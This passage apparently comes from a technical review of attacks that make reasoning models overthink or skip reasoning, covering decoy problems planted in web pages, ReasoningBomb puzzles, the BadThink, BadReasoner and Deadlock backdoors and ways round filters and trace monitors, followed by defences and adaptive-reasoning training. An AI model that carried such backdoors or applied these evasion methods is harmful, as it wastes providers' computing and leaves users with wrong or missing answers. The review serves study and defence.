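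OTora extends the idea to agents. It first makes an agent call tools too often, then optimises text that makes the agent reason for longer, while preserving the result of the task. The extra tool calls can waste tokens even if each reasoning trace is short, because every call starts another round of reasoning. The search relies on repeated trials against the running agent, so it would be harder to hide than planting a decoy prepared elsewhere.

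### Models altered to overthink

An attacker who supplies or fine-tunes a model can train it to waste its reasoning. BadThink and BadReasoner, two backdoors from 2025, use training examples that pair a trigger with an unnecessarily long reasoning trace. The final answers stay correct.

BadReasoner also lets the attacker choose how much extra reasoning the model produces. The more times its trigger appears in a training example, the more verbose that example's reasoning trace is. An attacker could therefore keep the increase small enough to pass as ordinary variation.

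Deadlock, an attack described by Wang and colleagues, instead drives a model into a nearly endless loop by making it generate a word such as "Wait" or "But" whenever it finishes a reasoning step. The attack changes the numerical representation of a trigger token inside the model, so an outsider can't reproduce it just by typing that token into an unaltered copy.

A model caught in an endless loop continues until it reaches the hard cap, so the cap determines exactly how much text it generates. The user gets no answer, and the trace may contain repetition that simple software can recognise. With a decoy problem or BadThink, the trace is long but coherent, and the model finishes by itself and answers the question. These attacks may waste less per request, but the user has no obvious reason to complain, and a check for repeated text has no obvious repetition to flag.

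The effect of ReasoningBomb depends on the model. With prompts limited to 128 tokens, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 generated an average of 32,530 tokens out of a possible 32,768, so nearly every response must have come close to the cap or hit it. GPT-5 averaged 9,746 tokens, far below its cap of 64,000. A model can reach the cap without looping if it keeps trying new calculations on a puzzle that has no solution.

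### How much computing time an attacker can take

The damage to a shared service depends on how many requests are attacks and how expensive they are compared with ordinary ones. Suppose a fraction f of requests are attacks, and each uses a times as much computation as an ordinary request. Out of every unit of requests, the attacks then use fa and the ordinary requests use 1 − f, so the attackers' share of computation is

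fa / (fa + 1 − f).

Liu and colleagues report that their attack prompts use six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary ones. With a = 6.5 and 10% of requests coming from attackers, the formula puts the attackers' share of computing time at 0.65 / 1.55, or 42%. But in their simulation of a server, attackers who sent 10% of requests took 64.3% of the computing time, which corresponds to a value of about 16 for a.

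The two results compare the attack with different ordinary requests. The six-to-seven-fold figure averages SimpleQA with SimpleBench, whose trick questions require more reasoning. The simulation used only SimpleQA, whose short factual questions took an average of 1,158 tokens across the ten models. This difference is enough to explain the gap, since 18,759 / 1,158 is 16.2. That ratio's close match to the simulation's result is partly luck, because the simulation measured time on a single server while the token counts are averages across ten models.

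The estimated damage therefore depends heavily on the choice of ordinary traffic. The table applies the formula to the same attack, with 10% of requests malicious, for different kinds of legitimate use.

| Ordinary requests | Average tokens | a | Attackers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 1,158 | 16.2 | 64% |
| SimpleBench | 4,267 | 4.4 | 33% |
| AIME 2024 | 11,926 | 1.6 | 15% |

These attacks could harm a service that mostly answers quick factual questions much more than one whose customers already send difficult mathematics. Attackers on the mathematics service would take only slightly more than their proportional share of the computation.

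The simulation also varied the limit on response length. The last column shows the drop in ordinary requests completed per minute when 10% of traffic was malicious.

| Response limit | Attackers' share of time | Implied a | Fall in ordinary requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 27.4% | 3.4 | 28.5% |
| 8,192 tokens | 43.0% | 6.8 | 34.1% |
| 16,384 tokens | 57.2% | 12.0 | 44.7% |
| 32,768 tokens | 64.3% | 16.2 | 49.8% |

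At the highest limit, the value in the last column is smaller than expected. If attackers take 64.3% of the time, ordinary users should complete 64.3% fewer requests, unless the remaining ordinary questions are quicker to answer. Replacing some of the simulation's 100 ordinary questions with attacks could have contributed to the difference, as could variation in response length between runs.

The results for small attacks are especially uncertain. When 1% of requests were malicious, they took 20.7% of the time at the highest limit, which implies that a is about 26. With a = 16.2, the formula gives 14%. The 1% was a single prompt out of 100, and it may have produced an unusually long response.

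The simulated server also handled one request at a time, on eight processors. Large services process many requests together and can spread them over many machines, so these percentages are hard to apply to them directly. An attacker would also find it difficult to reach a 10% share of requests at that scale. If a service received a million ordinary requests a day, the attacker would have to send about 111,000 malicious ones. At 100 requests a day per account, that would take more than 1,100 accounts.

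Planted decoys avoid that difficulty because ordinary users send the requests. On SQuAD, Kumar and colleagues' generic decoy added about 330 tokens to the input, and o1 generated about 7,500 tokens. The amplification ratio is only about 23, far below ReasoningBomb's 287, but the attacker writes the decoy once and it takes effect again in every later request that includes the page. The total waste is limited by how often applications fetch the poisoned page.

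### Experiments and real incidents

The researchers measured the token counts in these studies, some of them on commercial services, by sending the requests themselves. Liu and colleagues simulated the loss of service to other users. Estimating the harm in practice would also require knowing how often attackers use these methods and how much of a provider's traffic they control.

Each study cites a real event, but neither event establishes that anyone has deliberately made a model waste its reasoning. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2025 Associated Press report in which DeepSeek said it had suffered "large-scale malicious attacks". An attacker can overload a service by sending a huge number of requests, so the report doesn't show that anyone exploited the model's reasoning. Liu and colleagues cite a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that users' polite phrases cost the company tens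 of millions of dollars. If he is right, small additions become expensive across many conversations, but the users had no harmful intent.

A sudden rise in token use could come from a slowdown attack, but customers may also have started asking harder questions, or a model update may have lengthened the model's traces. To check for an attack, the provider could look for decoy problems in the full traces.

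## Detecting these attacks and limiting their damage

A provider or developer can defend against these attacks before the model reads a request, while it reasons, or after many requests by checking each account's usage. Most published methods for shortening reasoning aim to save money on ordinary traffic. Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed resource consumption threats, found that only a small subset explicitly defends against attackers and that there is no standard way to evaluate those defences. The available results come from separate experiments, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

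### Filtering or rewriting the input

An application can screen web pages and files for decoy problems before passing them to the model. Kumar and colleagues tried three existing detectors, Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard, on documents containing their generic decoy, and none flagged it. Such tools look for harmful requests and suspicious strings, but a decoy is a harmless mathematics problem.

Kumar and colleagues then used MuSR stories to test two defences that change the document. One had GPT-4o remove everything irrelevant to the user's question, and the other paraphrased the document to disrupt the decoy.

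| Defence | Decoy | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 540 | 60% |
| None | Generic | 3,710 | 100% |
| Filtering | Generic | 3,030 | 0% |
| Filtering | Fitted to the story | 450 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | Generic | 250 | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | Fitted to the story | 820 | 40% |

With the generic decoy, most of the extra reasoning remained after filtering, and the answers were unrelated to the question. The filter probably removed the story and kept the decoy, which is presented as essential to the user's question. With the fitted decoy, filtering stopped the extra reasoning but halved the accuracy, because the decoy was mixed with information the model needed. (In their text, Kumar and colleagues give this accuracy as 40%, not 30%.) An attacker who expects a filter can therefore fit the decoy to the document and cause wrong answers instead of a high bill.

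Paraphrasing worked better. The fitted decoy added only 280 tokens, although accuracy was still 20 points below normal.

These results are weak evidence. Every accuracy figure is a multiple of 10%, so the test may have used as few as ten questions. The undefended attack also appears to raise accuracy from 60% to 100%, a gain that Kumar and colleagues' larger tests do not support. The comparison didn't test filtering or paraphrasing on clean documents, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy ordinary users would lose.

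Paraphrasing would also add processing to ordinary users' requests. The FreshQA inputs averaged about 7,300 tokens, so a full paraphrase would generate more tokens than the 6,600 that the decoy added to o1's reasoning. A cheap model could do the paraphrasing, but the application would have to paraphrase every document, whether or not it was poisoned.

When the attacker is the user, the provider has to screen the prompt itself. Liu and colleagues combined a filter for improbable text with a GPT-4o judge that decided whether a prompt seemed intended to cause excessive reasoning. They counted a prompt as caught if either flagged it. The table shows the results and how many tokens Qwen3-32B generated for each kind of prompt.

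| Prompts | Average tokens generated | Caught on input |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (ordinary) | 1,394 | 0% |
| AIME 2024 (ordinary) | 12,662 | 0% |
| Engorgio (optimised gibberish) | 199 | 100% |
| AutoDoS | 5,477 | 100% |
| OverThink | 2,556 | 10.0% |
| CatAttack | 5,034 | 2.7% |
| Puzzles from an untrained model | 12,369 | 2.2% |
| ReasoningBomb, 512-token limit | 19,698 | 0.2% |

The two checks caught every Engorgio prompt, but those prompts made models generate fewer tokens than ordinary questions did. The checks missed almost all of the ReasoningBomb prompts, which made models generate the most tokens. They also missed about 98% of the puzzles written by an untrained model, so ReasoningBomb avoids detection mostly because its puzzles look ordinary, not because of its training. ReasoningBomb was not trained against these detectors, so an attacker who adapted to them might avoid detection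 even more often.

### Protecting the end-of-thinking marker

Some attacks put the end-of-thinking marker in the prompt so that the model stops reasoning early. Serving software can prevent this by encoding any marker in outside text as ordinary characters instead of the special token. Users can still ask about the marker or share code that contains it, whereas deleting it from their text would damage those requests.

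This protection doesn't stop an optimised suffix or a backdoor, because in those attacks the model generates the marker itself. An attacker may also be able to imitate a reasoning trace without markers. Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026), in *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, tested prompts containing false reasoning meant to make a model reveal customer data. They ran 100 prompts on three models, ten times each with the tags that normally surround a trace and ten times without.

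Removing the tags cut the success rate from 13.4% to 3.8% on GLM-5.3-Flash and from 13.5% to 9.8% on Qwen3.8-27B. On a third model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, removing them made no clear difference (10.6% with tags and 11.8% without). On the first two models, a larger share of the remaining leaks appeared only in the reasoning trace, where a filter that checks answers would miss them. Illendula and colleagues conclude that removing tags is an unreliable defence. The experiment doesn't measure how well tag removal works against prompts that close the trace early, because its prompts planted false conclusions instead.

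### Minimum and maximum lengths

One possible defence against think-less attacks is to block the end-of-thinking marker until the trace reaches a minimum length, say 500 tokens. But GPT-5 needed only about 150 reasoning tokens per SQuAD question in Kumar and colleagues' tests, so this minimum would add at least 350 tokens per question. At the $10 per million output tokens they list for GPT-5, a million such questions would cost an extra $3,500.

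The attacker can respond by filling the required tokens with irrelevant work. A backdoor could make the model repeat the question until it reaches 500 tokens and then answer without reasoning about it. It is still unknown how well a minimum works against suffixes and backdoors.

A limit on output length reduces the damage from slowdown attacks, and lower limits reduced it further in Liu and colleagues' server simulation. But the ordinary requests in that simulation were short factual questions, so it didn't measure the main drawback of a low limit, which is that it cuts off ordinary requests that need long reasoning. Qwen3-32B used more than 12,000 tokens on average for AIME problems, so a 4,096-token limit would stop many of its attempts early. Liu and colleagues say providers often choose limits of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens for this reason.

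An application with a narrow purpose can use a tighter limit. On SQuAD, the generic decoy made o1 use 7,280 extra tokens, and a reasoning limit of 1,000 tokens would cut that to at most 840. However, the model might use all 1,000 tokens on the decoy, and then even a forced answer would come from reasoning that never considered the user's question.

Kumar and colleagues also suggest setting the effort level from the user's question alone. If the software also considers the document, an attacker can use it to make the task look harder and get a larger reasoning budget. They did not test this suggestion, and it could give too little reasoning to a short request about a difficult document, such as "check the proof in this file".

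### Whether short traces are easy to flag

Zaremba and colleagues noted that whoever runs a model can see when a think-less attack has made its trace unusually short. But many ordinary traces are also short. Claude skips reasoning altogether on some simple requests, and in an application that answers factual questions, an alarm for every trace under 200 tokens would go off constantly. An empty trace would stand out much more in a service for competition mathematics, where traces normally contain thousands of tokens.

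A better alarm would compare each trace with the length expected for that request. The length predictor that Liu and colleagues built for their attack could in principle do this, but it ordered only about 71% of new prompt pairs correctly. It also reads the whole prompt, so if the prompt contains a suffix that suppresses reasoning, a good predictor might predict a short trace, and the alarm would then miss the attack.

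The attacker can also make detection harder by shortening the trace only slightly. When Liu and colleagues ran each AIME problem three times, half the gap between the longest and shortest responses averaged 18% of the mean length. An attack that cut reasoning by a fifth could easily look like this ordinary variation, though it might also do less damage. Short traces are therefore easy to flag when the attack removes nearly all the reasoning and the application's normal requests all need a lot of it.

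### Why long traces are harder to judge

Legitimate hard problems also produce long traces. Nemotron-3's traces averaged 23,191 tokens on AIME problems and 28,537 on ReasoningBomb prompts with the 256-token limit, so a length threshold low enough to catch most of the attacks would also flag many AIME problems.

Besides measuring the trace, a monitor can read it. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the first 2,000 tokens of each response, because waiting for the rest would waste the tokens that the monitor is meant to save. GPT-4o flagged 1.3% of ReasoningBomb responses and 1.1% of AIME responses. With 30 AIME problems and three runs of each, 1.1% would be a single response, so the test found no meaningful difference between the two. Together, this monitor and the input checks caught 1.6% of the attacks.

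A planted decoy should be easier to recognise in a trace, because it has little to do with the user's question. If someone asks about a murder mystery and the model starts calculating expected rewards, even a small monitoring model might notice. Kumar and colleagues propose such a monitor but did not test it. A decoy written to fit the question would look more relevant. They also cite research in which pressure in the prompt made models write more cryptic traces. With ReasoningBomb, this kind of monitor has no mismatch between question and trace to detect, because the puzzle is the user's question.

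False alarms are a problem even for a much better detector. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 0.1% are attacks. The detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests. It raises 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only 8% of its alarms are correct. In general,

share of alarms that are correct = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of requests that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The table keeps the detection rate at 90%.

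| Attacks among requests | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 10% | 1% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

If an alarm ends the request, the detector in the first row denies answers to 11 honest users for every attack it stops. Those users probably asked the hardest questions, since their traces look most like attacks. Forcing the model to answer after an alarm would do less harm, because many of the interrupted traces would already contain enough work for a correct answer.

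### Monitoring the model's attention

In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish useful long reasoning from waste using the model's *attention weights*, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Their monitor, RADAR, uses these weights to sort reasoning traces into four states.

| State | How the researchers defined it |
|---|---|
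| Direct answering | Reaches an answer without reconsidering anything |
| Effective reflection | Reconsiders one to five times, makes progress and answers |
| Excessive reflection | Reconsiders more than five times with little further progress |
| Persistent looping | Repeats nearly the same words until it reaches the token limit |

RADAR tracks how the model divides its attention between the prompt and the text it has generated. It also looks at tokens that appear in both places and compares how the model distributes its attention among them. If q_P(v) is token v's share of the attention given to the prompt, and q_G(v) its share of the attention given to the generated text, the similarity is

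1 − ½ Σ |q_P(v) − q_G(v)|.

Suppose the only shared tokens are "eggs" and "muffins". They receive 60% and 40% of the attention in the prompt, but 20% and 80% in the generated text. The similarity is 1 − ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.6. On a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, similarity averaged 0.81 for direct answering and 0.71 for effective reflection, but only 0.12 for excessive reflection and 0.39 for looping. The measure works less well on some models, such as GLM-4.7-Flash, where looping traces averaged 0.75, close to normal.

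A simple classifier combines these two measurements with the number of tokens generated so far. It identified the correct state 89.8% of the time on average across five open models, although some of the test examples came from the same datasets and attacks as its training examples. It did poorly on some ordinary economics questions and on attacks that failed to cause a loop. In one such attack, a model correctly calculated that a bag of sweets weighed 2,600 grams, then kept proposing other interpretations until it stopped at 2,583 tokens. Zhang and colleagues argue that the classifier was right to detect excessive reflection there.

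In successful attacks based on missing premises, the classifier's estimated probability of excessive reflection or looping reached 50% after about 450 tokens on average, while repetition began at about 4,450. Traces with effective reflection were much longer than 450 tokens, averaging between 1,500 and 2,700 depending on the model, which suggests that the classifier doesn't rely on length alone. But the timing results include only successful attacks, so they don't show how many ordinary traces would cross the same threshold.

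When the classifier is confident enough that a trace is going wrong, the software adjusts the attention weights in selected layers towards the pattern of normal traces until the reasoning ends. The table shows how this affected the share of responses to attacks that ended in a loop and the accuracy on ordinary questions.

| Model | Loop rate, before → after | Ordinary accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
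| Distilled R1, 8B | 56.0% → 40.0% | 66.4% → 65.6% |
| Distilled R1, 14B | 40.8% → 24.8% | 72.8% → 74.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.4% → 18.4% | 71.2% → 76.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.8% → 26.4% | 65.6% → 69.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.8% → 26.4% | 61.6% → 72.0% |
| Average | 37.0% → 27.2% | 67.5% → 71.5% |

The intervention prevented about a quarter of the loops without clearly reducing ordinary accuracy. (The paper's conclusion gives the average before the intervention as 36.8%.) The benefit varied widely between models. If each model gave 125 responses, which would fit the percentages, Qwen3.6-27B had only three fewer loops.

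The explanation for these results is less convincing. The paper describes its first measurement as attention to the prompt, but the formula adds up attention to the generated text. A classifier can learn from either because the two sum to about 1, but the mismatch makes it hard to tell what the model attends to as a loop develops.

Only the model's operator can use this defence, because it requires reading and changing attention weights during generation. Zhang and colleagues did not systematically test it on loops that arise without an attack, which they found too rare to collect in large numbers. They also did not test it against OverThink or ReasoningBomb, which can produce long traces without repetition. They did not test an attacker with a copy of an open model, who could search for prompts that waste tokens while keeping the model's attention close to normal.

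### Limiting use by account

Many subscriptions limit how many messages an account can send, which does little against an attacker whose messages each make the model generate unusually many tokens. With 100 messages a day, an attacker using ReasoningBomb's 256-token version could make a model generate about 1.9 million tokens. A limit of 500,000 generated tokens per account would stop the attacker after about 27 such messages, while still letting an honest user ask about 430 short factual questions or 42 AIME problems, based on the average output lengths in Liu and colleagues' tests.

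The attacker can respond by opening more accounts, as Liu and colleagues assume. In the earlier example of a service with a million ordinary requests a day, the attacker needed about 1,100 accounts. Under the 500,000-token limit, the attacker would need about 4,200 accounts to generate the same number of tokens.

A provider could try to link these accounts by looking for similar prompts. Without a reward for variety, ReasoningBomb's prompts had an average similarity of 0.99, where 1 means nearly identical. Adding the reward reduced this to 0.54. Liu and colleagues also suggest that providers could save computation on repeated prompts by storing the results of processing them. This would save very little on a 60-token prompt that produces a 17,000-token response, because nearly all the computation goes into generating the response.

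Account limits can make planted decoys more harmful, because the extra tokens count against the honest user who asked the question, while the attacker doesn't need an account. An allowance of 500,000 generated tokens would cover about 2,600 SQuAD questions at o1's normal rate, but only 67 if every question involved a poisoned page.

Agents also need a limit for the whole task, since a cap on each request doesn't stop them from making more requests. The survey by Zhang and colleagues recommends protecting intermediate reasoning, tool calls and long sequences of steps as well as the final output. It also describes PD³F, a defence that schedules requests and raises the probability of the token that ends a response. Scheduling can keep a few very long requests from delaying everyone else, though honest users with hard problems may have to wait longer.

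### Limiting the loss or making an attack less likely

If an attacker sends N requests and each response stops at C tokens, the cost of the generated tokens cannot exceed

N × C × price per token.

At $10 per million tokens, responses to a thousand attacks cost at most $328 if each response is limited to 32,768 tokens. Lowering the limit to 8,192 tokens reduces the maximum to $82. With the higher limit, a detector that stops 90% of the attacks before generation begins would reduce the expected cost to $33. But if the attacker finds a prompt that the detector misses and reuses it with small changes, the cost can return to $328.

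| Defence | What it guarantees | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each response | A maximum number of tokens per request | Send more requests, or leave a user without an answer |
| Token limit for an account or task | A maximum number of tokens for that account or task | Open more accounts, or use up an honest user's allowance |
| Minimum length | A minimum number of reasoning tokens | Fill the trace with irrelevant text |
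| Encoding typed markers as ordinary text | Outside text cannot insert the special token | Make the model generate the marker itself |
| Filters, paraphrasing, and trace or attention monitors | No fixed limit on the loss | Find an input that gets through |

The first two defences limit the cost of slowdown attacks. None of the five limits the harm from a think-less attack, because a single wrong or unsafe response may be enough to cause it. A developer can limit that harm for an agent by restricting its tools, for example by requiring the user's approval before the agent sends an email or transfers money.

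## Training a model to decide how much to reason

Some researchers are training models to decide how much reasoning each problem needs, instead of relying on a fixed cap. The theory they draw on is older than language models.

### When another step is worth taking

In 1991, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out *rational metareasoning*, a theory of how an agent should decide what to think about and when to stop. The agent should continue only while it expects the improvement in its decision to be worth more than the extra computation costs. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write this *value of computation* as

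VOC(c, b) = E[max E(U(a′) | b′) − max E(U(a) | b)] − cost(c).

Here b is the agent's current beliefs, c is a possible computation, and b′ is the beliefs the agent would have after it. U(a) is the value of an action a, which for a language model means giving a particular answer. The brackets compare the answer that looks best after the computation with the one that looks best now, and the outer E averages over the computation's possible results. If no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop computing and act.

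Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a model is 70% confident in answer A and 30% in answer B. It can run a check that reveals the correct answer but deducts 0.05 points. Answering now earns 0.7 points on average, and answering after the check earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so checking gains 0.25 points. If the model were already 98% confident in A, answering now would earn 0.98 points on average. Checking would then lose 0.03 points, so the model should answer without it.

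A computation that can't change the decision has no benefit. Liu (1999) lists this as a reason not to compute, along with requiring too many resources, in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of part of Russell and Wefald's book. But a step that changes nothing by itself may still make a later step useful. Suppose each check carries a penalty of 0.01, and the first would move the model's confidence in answer A to either 60% or 80%, with equal probability. A remains the better answer either way. At 60%, however, a second check could move the confidence to 45% or 75%, and at 45% the model would switch to B. Running the second check only if confidence falls to 60% raises the expected score from 0.700 to 0.725, before subtracting an average penalty of 0.015.

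*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) proves that whenever a *myopic* rule, which looks only one step ahead, would continue computing, the best possible rule would too. The myopic rule can therefore err only by stopping too early. *Learning to select computations* (2017) avoids this problem by including the net benefit of the best continuation in the value of each computation. This matters for reasoning models because a single token rarely changes the answer, so a model that evaluated each token separately would stop almost at once.

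Hay and colleagues also prove that the average number of steps under the best rule can't exceed the benefit of perfect information divided by the penalty per step. In the example, that limit is 0.3 / 0.01, or 30 checks. A single run can still be much longer, as in a choice they describe where simulated successes and failures keep cancelling out. An occasional very long trace therefore doesn't prove that the stopping rule is bad, which is another difficulty for detectors that flag traces by length.

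### What the model can't observe

A model answering a live request doesn't have the quantities in this formula. It has no answer key and usually can't determine how much a mistake would harm the user. Calculating the expected benefit of a line of reasoning would require information about its possible results before doing it. The model's current confidence is an imperfect substitute, since models in the early-exit experiments repeatedly gave wrong answers that they later corrected. The burden of the extra computation is also uncertain, because models count their own tokens poorly and have no access to the provider's computing load. According to Liu's summary, the agent has to guess the utilities, and some approximation is unavoidable.

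In training, the developer does have the correct answers. De Sabbata and colleagues use them to score a trace z for a question x with correct answer y:

reward = log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x) − γ × length of z.

The first two terms measure how much the trace raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer. The last term subtracts γ for each token. If γ is 0.005, the penalty for a 200-token trace is 1.0. If the trace raises the probability from 10% to 80%, the total is 2.08 − 1.0 = 1.08. If it raises the probability from 90% to 99%, the total is 0.10 − 1.0 = −0.90.

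De Sabbata and colleagues had a model write four traces for each question, kept those with above-average rewards, fine-tuned the original model on them and repeated the process. p(y | x) is the same for all four traces, so it doesn't affect which ones are above average. When all four make the correct answer almost certain, the method keeps the shortest ones. When only a long trace leads to the answer, the method can keep it despite its length.

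On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the method averaged 63.5% accuracy with 146 tokens of reasoning, compared with 61.9% and 215 tokens for similar training that rewarded only correctness. The method also shortened a 3-billion-parameter model's reasoning and made it slightly more accurate. To check whether the models had learned to adapt or just to write less, De Sabbata and colleagues split the questions by whether the original model could answer them without reasoning. Every method produced shorter traces on the easy questions, and the team's reward increased the difference. But these traces are far shorter than those of current reasoning models, so the results are limited evidence about when to end a trace of 10,000 tokens.

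### Charging for length

A simpler approach, a *length penalty* for efficiency, reduces the reward for a correct answer as the reasoning trace grows. Unlike L1's penalty, which depends on a length stated in the prompt, it always gives the higher reward to whichever of two correct answers has the shorter trace. One version multiplies the reward by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens and γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9999 and a starting reward of 1, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.82 after 2,000 tokens and 0.14 after 20,000.

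Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, object that such a penalty discourages length equally on easy and hard problems. This is only partly a fault, because a model trained with a uniform penalty can in principle learn when longer reasoning is worthwhile. A short wrong answer earns no reward, so a long correct one still scores higher. Rational metareasoning can also apply the same penalty to every token, and it uses more tokens on hard problems because the benefit there is larger.

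The practical difficulty is the training signal because, as with L1, dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies small differences in reward between correct attempts. Training then puts as much weight on shortening easy answers as on solving hard problems. Kassenaar and colleagues remove that division, so small differences remain small. They also mention GRPO-LEAD, which measures length relative to other attempts in the same group and gives extra weight to difficult problems.

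### Three modes, step by step

Kassenaar and colleagues replaced the uniform penalty with an explicit choice. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 to begin each response with the word NoThink, Short or Long, and then answer in that mode. The model makes this choice as part of its ordinary output, so it needs no separately trained router.

During training, a NoThink response has to finish within 1,024 tokens and a Short response within 3,000. Long has no cap of its own, but the whole response must fit within about 16,000 tokens. An answer that runs past its mode's cap counts as wrong. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, and a response without a mode word gets −0.5. The table gives the reward for a correct answer in each mode.

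| Tokens after the mode word | NoThink | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| 800 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8,192 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

NoThink gives the highest reward for answers under about 800 tokens, Short for answers between there and 3,000, and Long for anything longer. Choosing NoThink or Short for a problem that needs 5,000 tokens gives no reward. Choosing Long for a 256-token answer gives a reward of 1.00, compared with 1.25 for NoThink. NoThink pushes the model to finish quickly but doesn't forbid reasoning.

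The original model never began with a mode word, so Kassenaar and colleagues forced it to in some attempts during the first 45 training steps. Of the eight attempts at each problem, they assigned two to each mode and let the model choose in the other two. After those 45 steps, the model chose the mode in every attempt.

They also adjusted each attempt's advantage by adding 1/3 minus its mode's share of the free attempts. If only 10% of those used NoThink, a correct NoThink attempt gained an extra 0.23. The adjustment never lowered a correct attempt's advantage or raised a wrong one's. It also never lowered the advantage of a wrong Long attempt, because Long handles the hardest problems.

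By the end of training, the model chose NoThink for about 20% of attempts, Short for 32% and Long for 47%. The next table compares it with the original model and with two models trained to use only one mode. Each cell gives accuracy, then average response length in tokens. AIME accuracy is averaged over the 2024 and 2025 problems.

| Benchmark | Original | Short only | Long only | Learned choice |
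|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 83.1%, 1,930 | 75.6%, 440 | 83.7%, 1,665 | 78.1%, 459 |
| MATH-500 | 79.6%, 4,743 | 72.7%, 2,030 | 80.2%, 4,507 | 78.2%, 2,810 |
| AIME | 24.8%, 12,266 | 19.2%, 7,259 | 26.4%, 11,881 | 24.9%, 10,716 |

Token use on MATH-500 fell by 41%, from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens according to the paper's summary. The detailed results have a slightly different starting figure but the same percentage reduction. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Token use fell by 76% on GSM8K and 13% on AIME, where most problems need long reasoning.

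Kassenaar and colleagues say that the model stayed within one or two points of the original, but it lost five on GSM8K. Training in the Long mode alone was more accurate on all three benchmarks and still saved some tokens, so it is the better choice for a developer who cares more about correct answers than cost.

Comparing the learned choice with a random one shows how much the choice itself contributes. A random mixture of the Short-only and Long-only models averaging 2,810 tokens would score about 75% on MATH-500, three points below the learned choice. On AIME, the random mixture would score less than half a point below it.

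The model also matched its choices to difficulty. On MATH-500, which labels problems by difficulty from 1 to 5, it used NoThink mostly on the easiest problems and Long mostly on the hardest, although it had never seen the labels. NoThink and Short became more accurate than Long during training, but by then they were handling the easier problems, so the difference doesn't show that brief reasoning works better.

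All these results come from three training runs of one small model on mathematics. The caps also have to suit the task, since caps chosen for competition problems might be too high for simple factual questions and too low for programming.

### Why training can collapse into one mode

During training, a model can *collapse* into using only one mode. If Long begins with a slight advantage, training makes the model choose it more often. Long then produces more of the correct answers that are rewarded, so it becomes more common still. Training can only compare modes that the model tries. If each attempt has a 5% chance of using Short, about a third of groups of eight will include at least one Short response. At 1%, fewer than 8% will. Once every attempt in a group uses Long, subtracting the group's average reward removes any information about which mode would have been better.

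Kassenaar and colleagues first tried two modes, Short and Long, on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Training collapsed within 30 to 50 steps in every configuration. The model always chose Long without a bonus for Short, and always chose Short when the bonus was large enough. Intermediate bonuses and stronger balancing didn't prevent the collapse.

The task gave the model little to learn from, because correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both difficulty levels and more tokens didn't solve the remaining problems. Responses that began with "Short" averaged around 1,000 tokens, the same as those that began with "Long", so the label also had little effect on behaviour. The later design therefore has strict caps, under which a model that writes "Short" and then reasons at length loses the reward.

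Other methods keep each reasoning mode in use during training in different ways. According to Kassenaar and colleagues, AdaptThink (2025) chooses between full reasoning and none, and uses importance sampling so that training includes the rare option from the start. Importance sampling draws both options and corrects for how often each appears. AutoThink introduces the choice in stages. AdaptThink and AutoThink each roughly halved response length on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model without losing accuracy. ARM and Thinkless begin with supervised examples of each mode. Thinkless also separates the training signals for the mode token and the response, because the single mode token could otherwise have almost no influence among thousands of response tokens.

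It is unclear how stable the three modes would be over a longer run. From step 60, Kassenaar and colleagues gave all correct answers the same reward, and they phased out the balancing adjustment by step 85. Training ended at step 90, so the modes had to last only five steps without the adjustment. With equal rewards, the uncapped Long mode is the safest choice for any problem, so longer training might have made it dominant again.

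### Choosing before reasoning is harder than stopping

A mode selector decides from the question alone, whereas an early-exit rule that wrongly continues can still stop at its next check. In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) describe mode selection as an early exit at step zero. They tested six early-exit methods by giving each one the question with an empty or ready-made trace, and also tried asking the model whether it needed to reason. The table compares some of these methods with full reasoning on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1.

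| How the method chooses | MATH-500, change in accuracy | MATH-500, tokens saved | GPQA-Diamond, change in accuracy | GPQA-Diamond, tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reasons | −15.0 | 81.0% | −28.3 | 91.9% |
| Asks the model to rate its confidence | −10.4 | 56.7% | −18.2 | 51.5% |
| Looks for repeated answers | −3.8 | 27.0% | −16.2 | 43.4% |
| Asks whether reasoning is needed | −3.0 | 17.5% | −8.6 | 18.0% |
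| Measures uncertainty in a trial answer | −0.4 | 5.6% | +0.5 | 20.8% |
| DEER (probability of a trial answer) | +0.2 | 4.6% | −0.5 | 2.1% |

The methods that saved many tokens also lost much of the accuracy, while DEER and the uncertainty measure preserved accuracy but usually saved few tokens. When Mo and colleagues used DEER to stop traces already in progress, it saved about 28% of tokens and lost 0.3 points of accuracy, though on different models and problems. DEER's signal appears more useful once the trace contains some work on the question.

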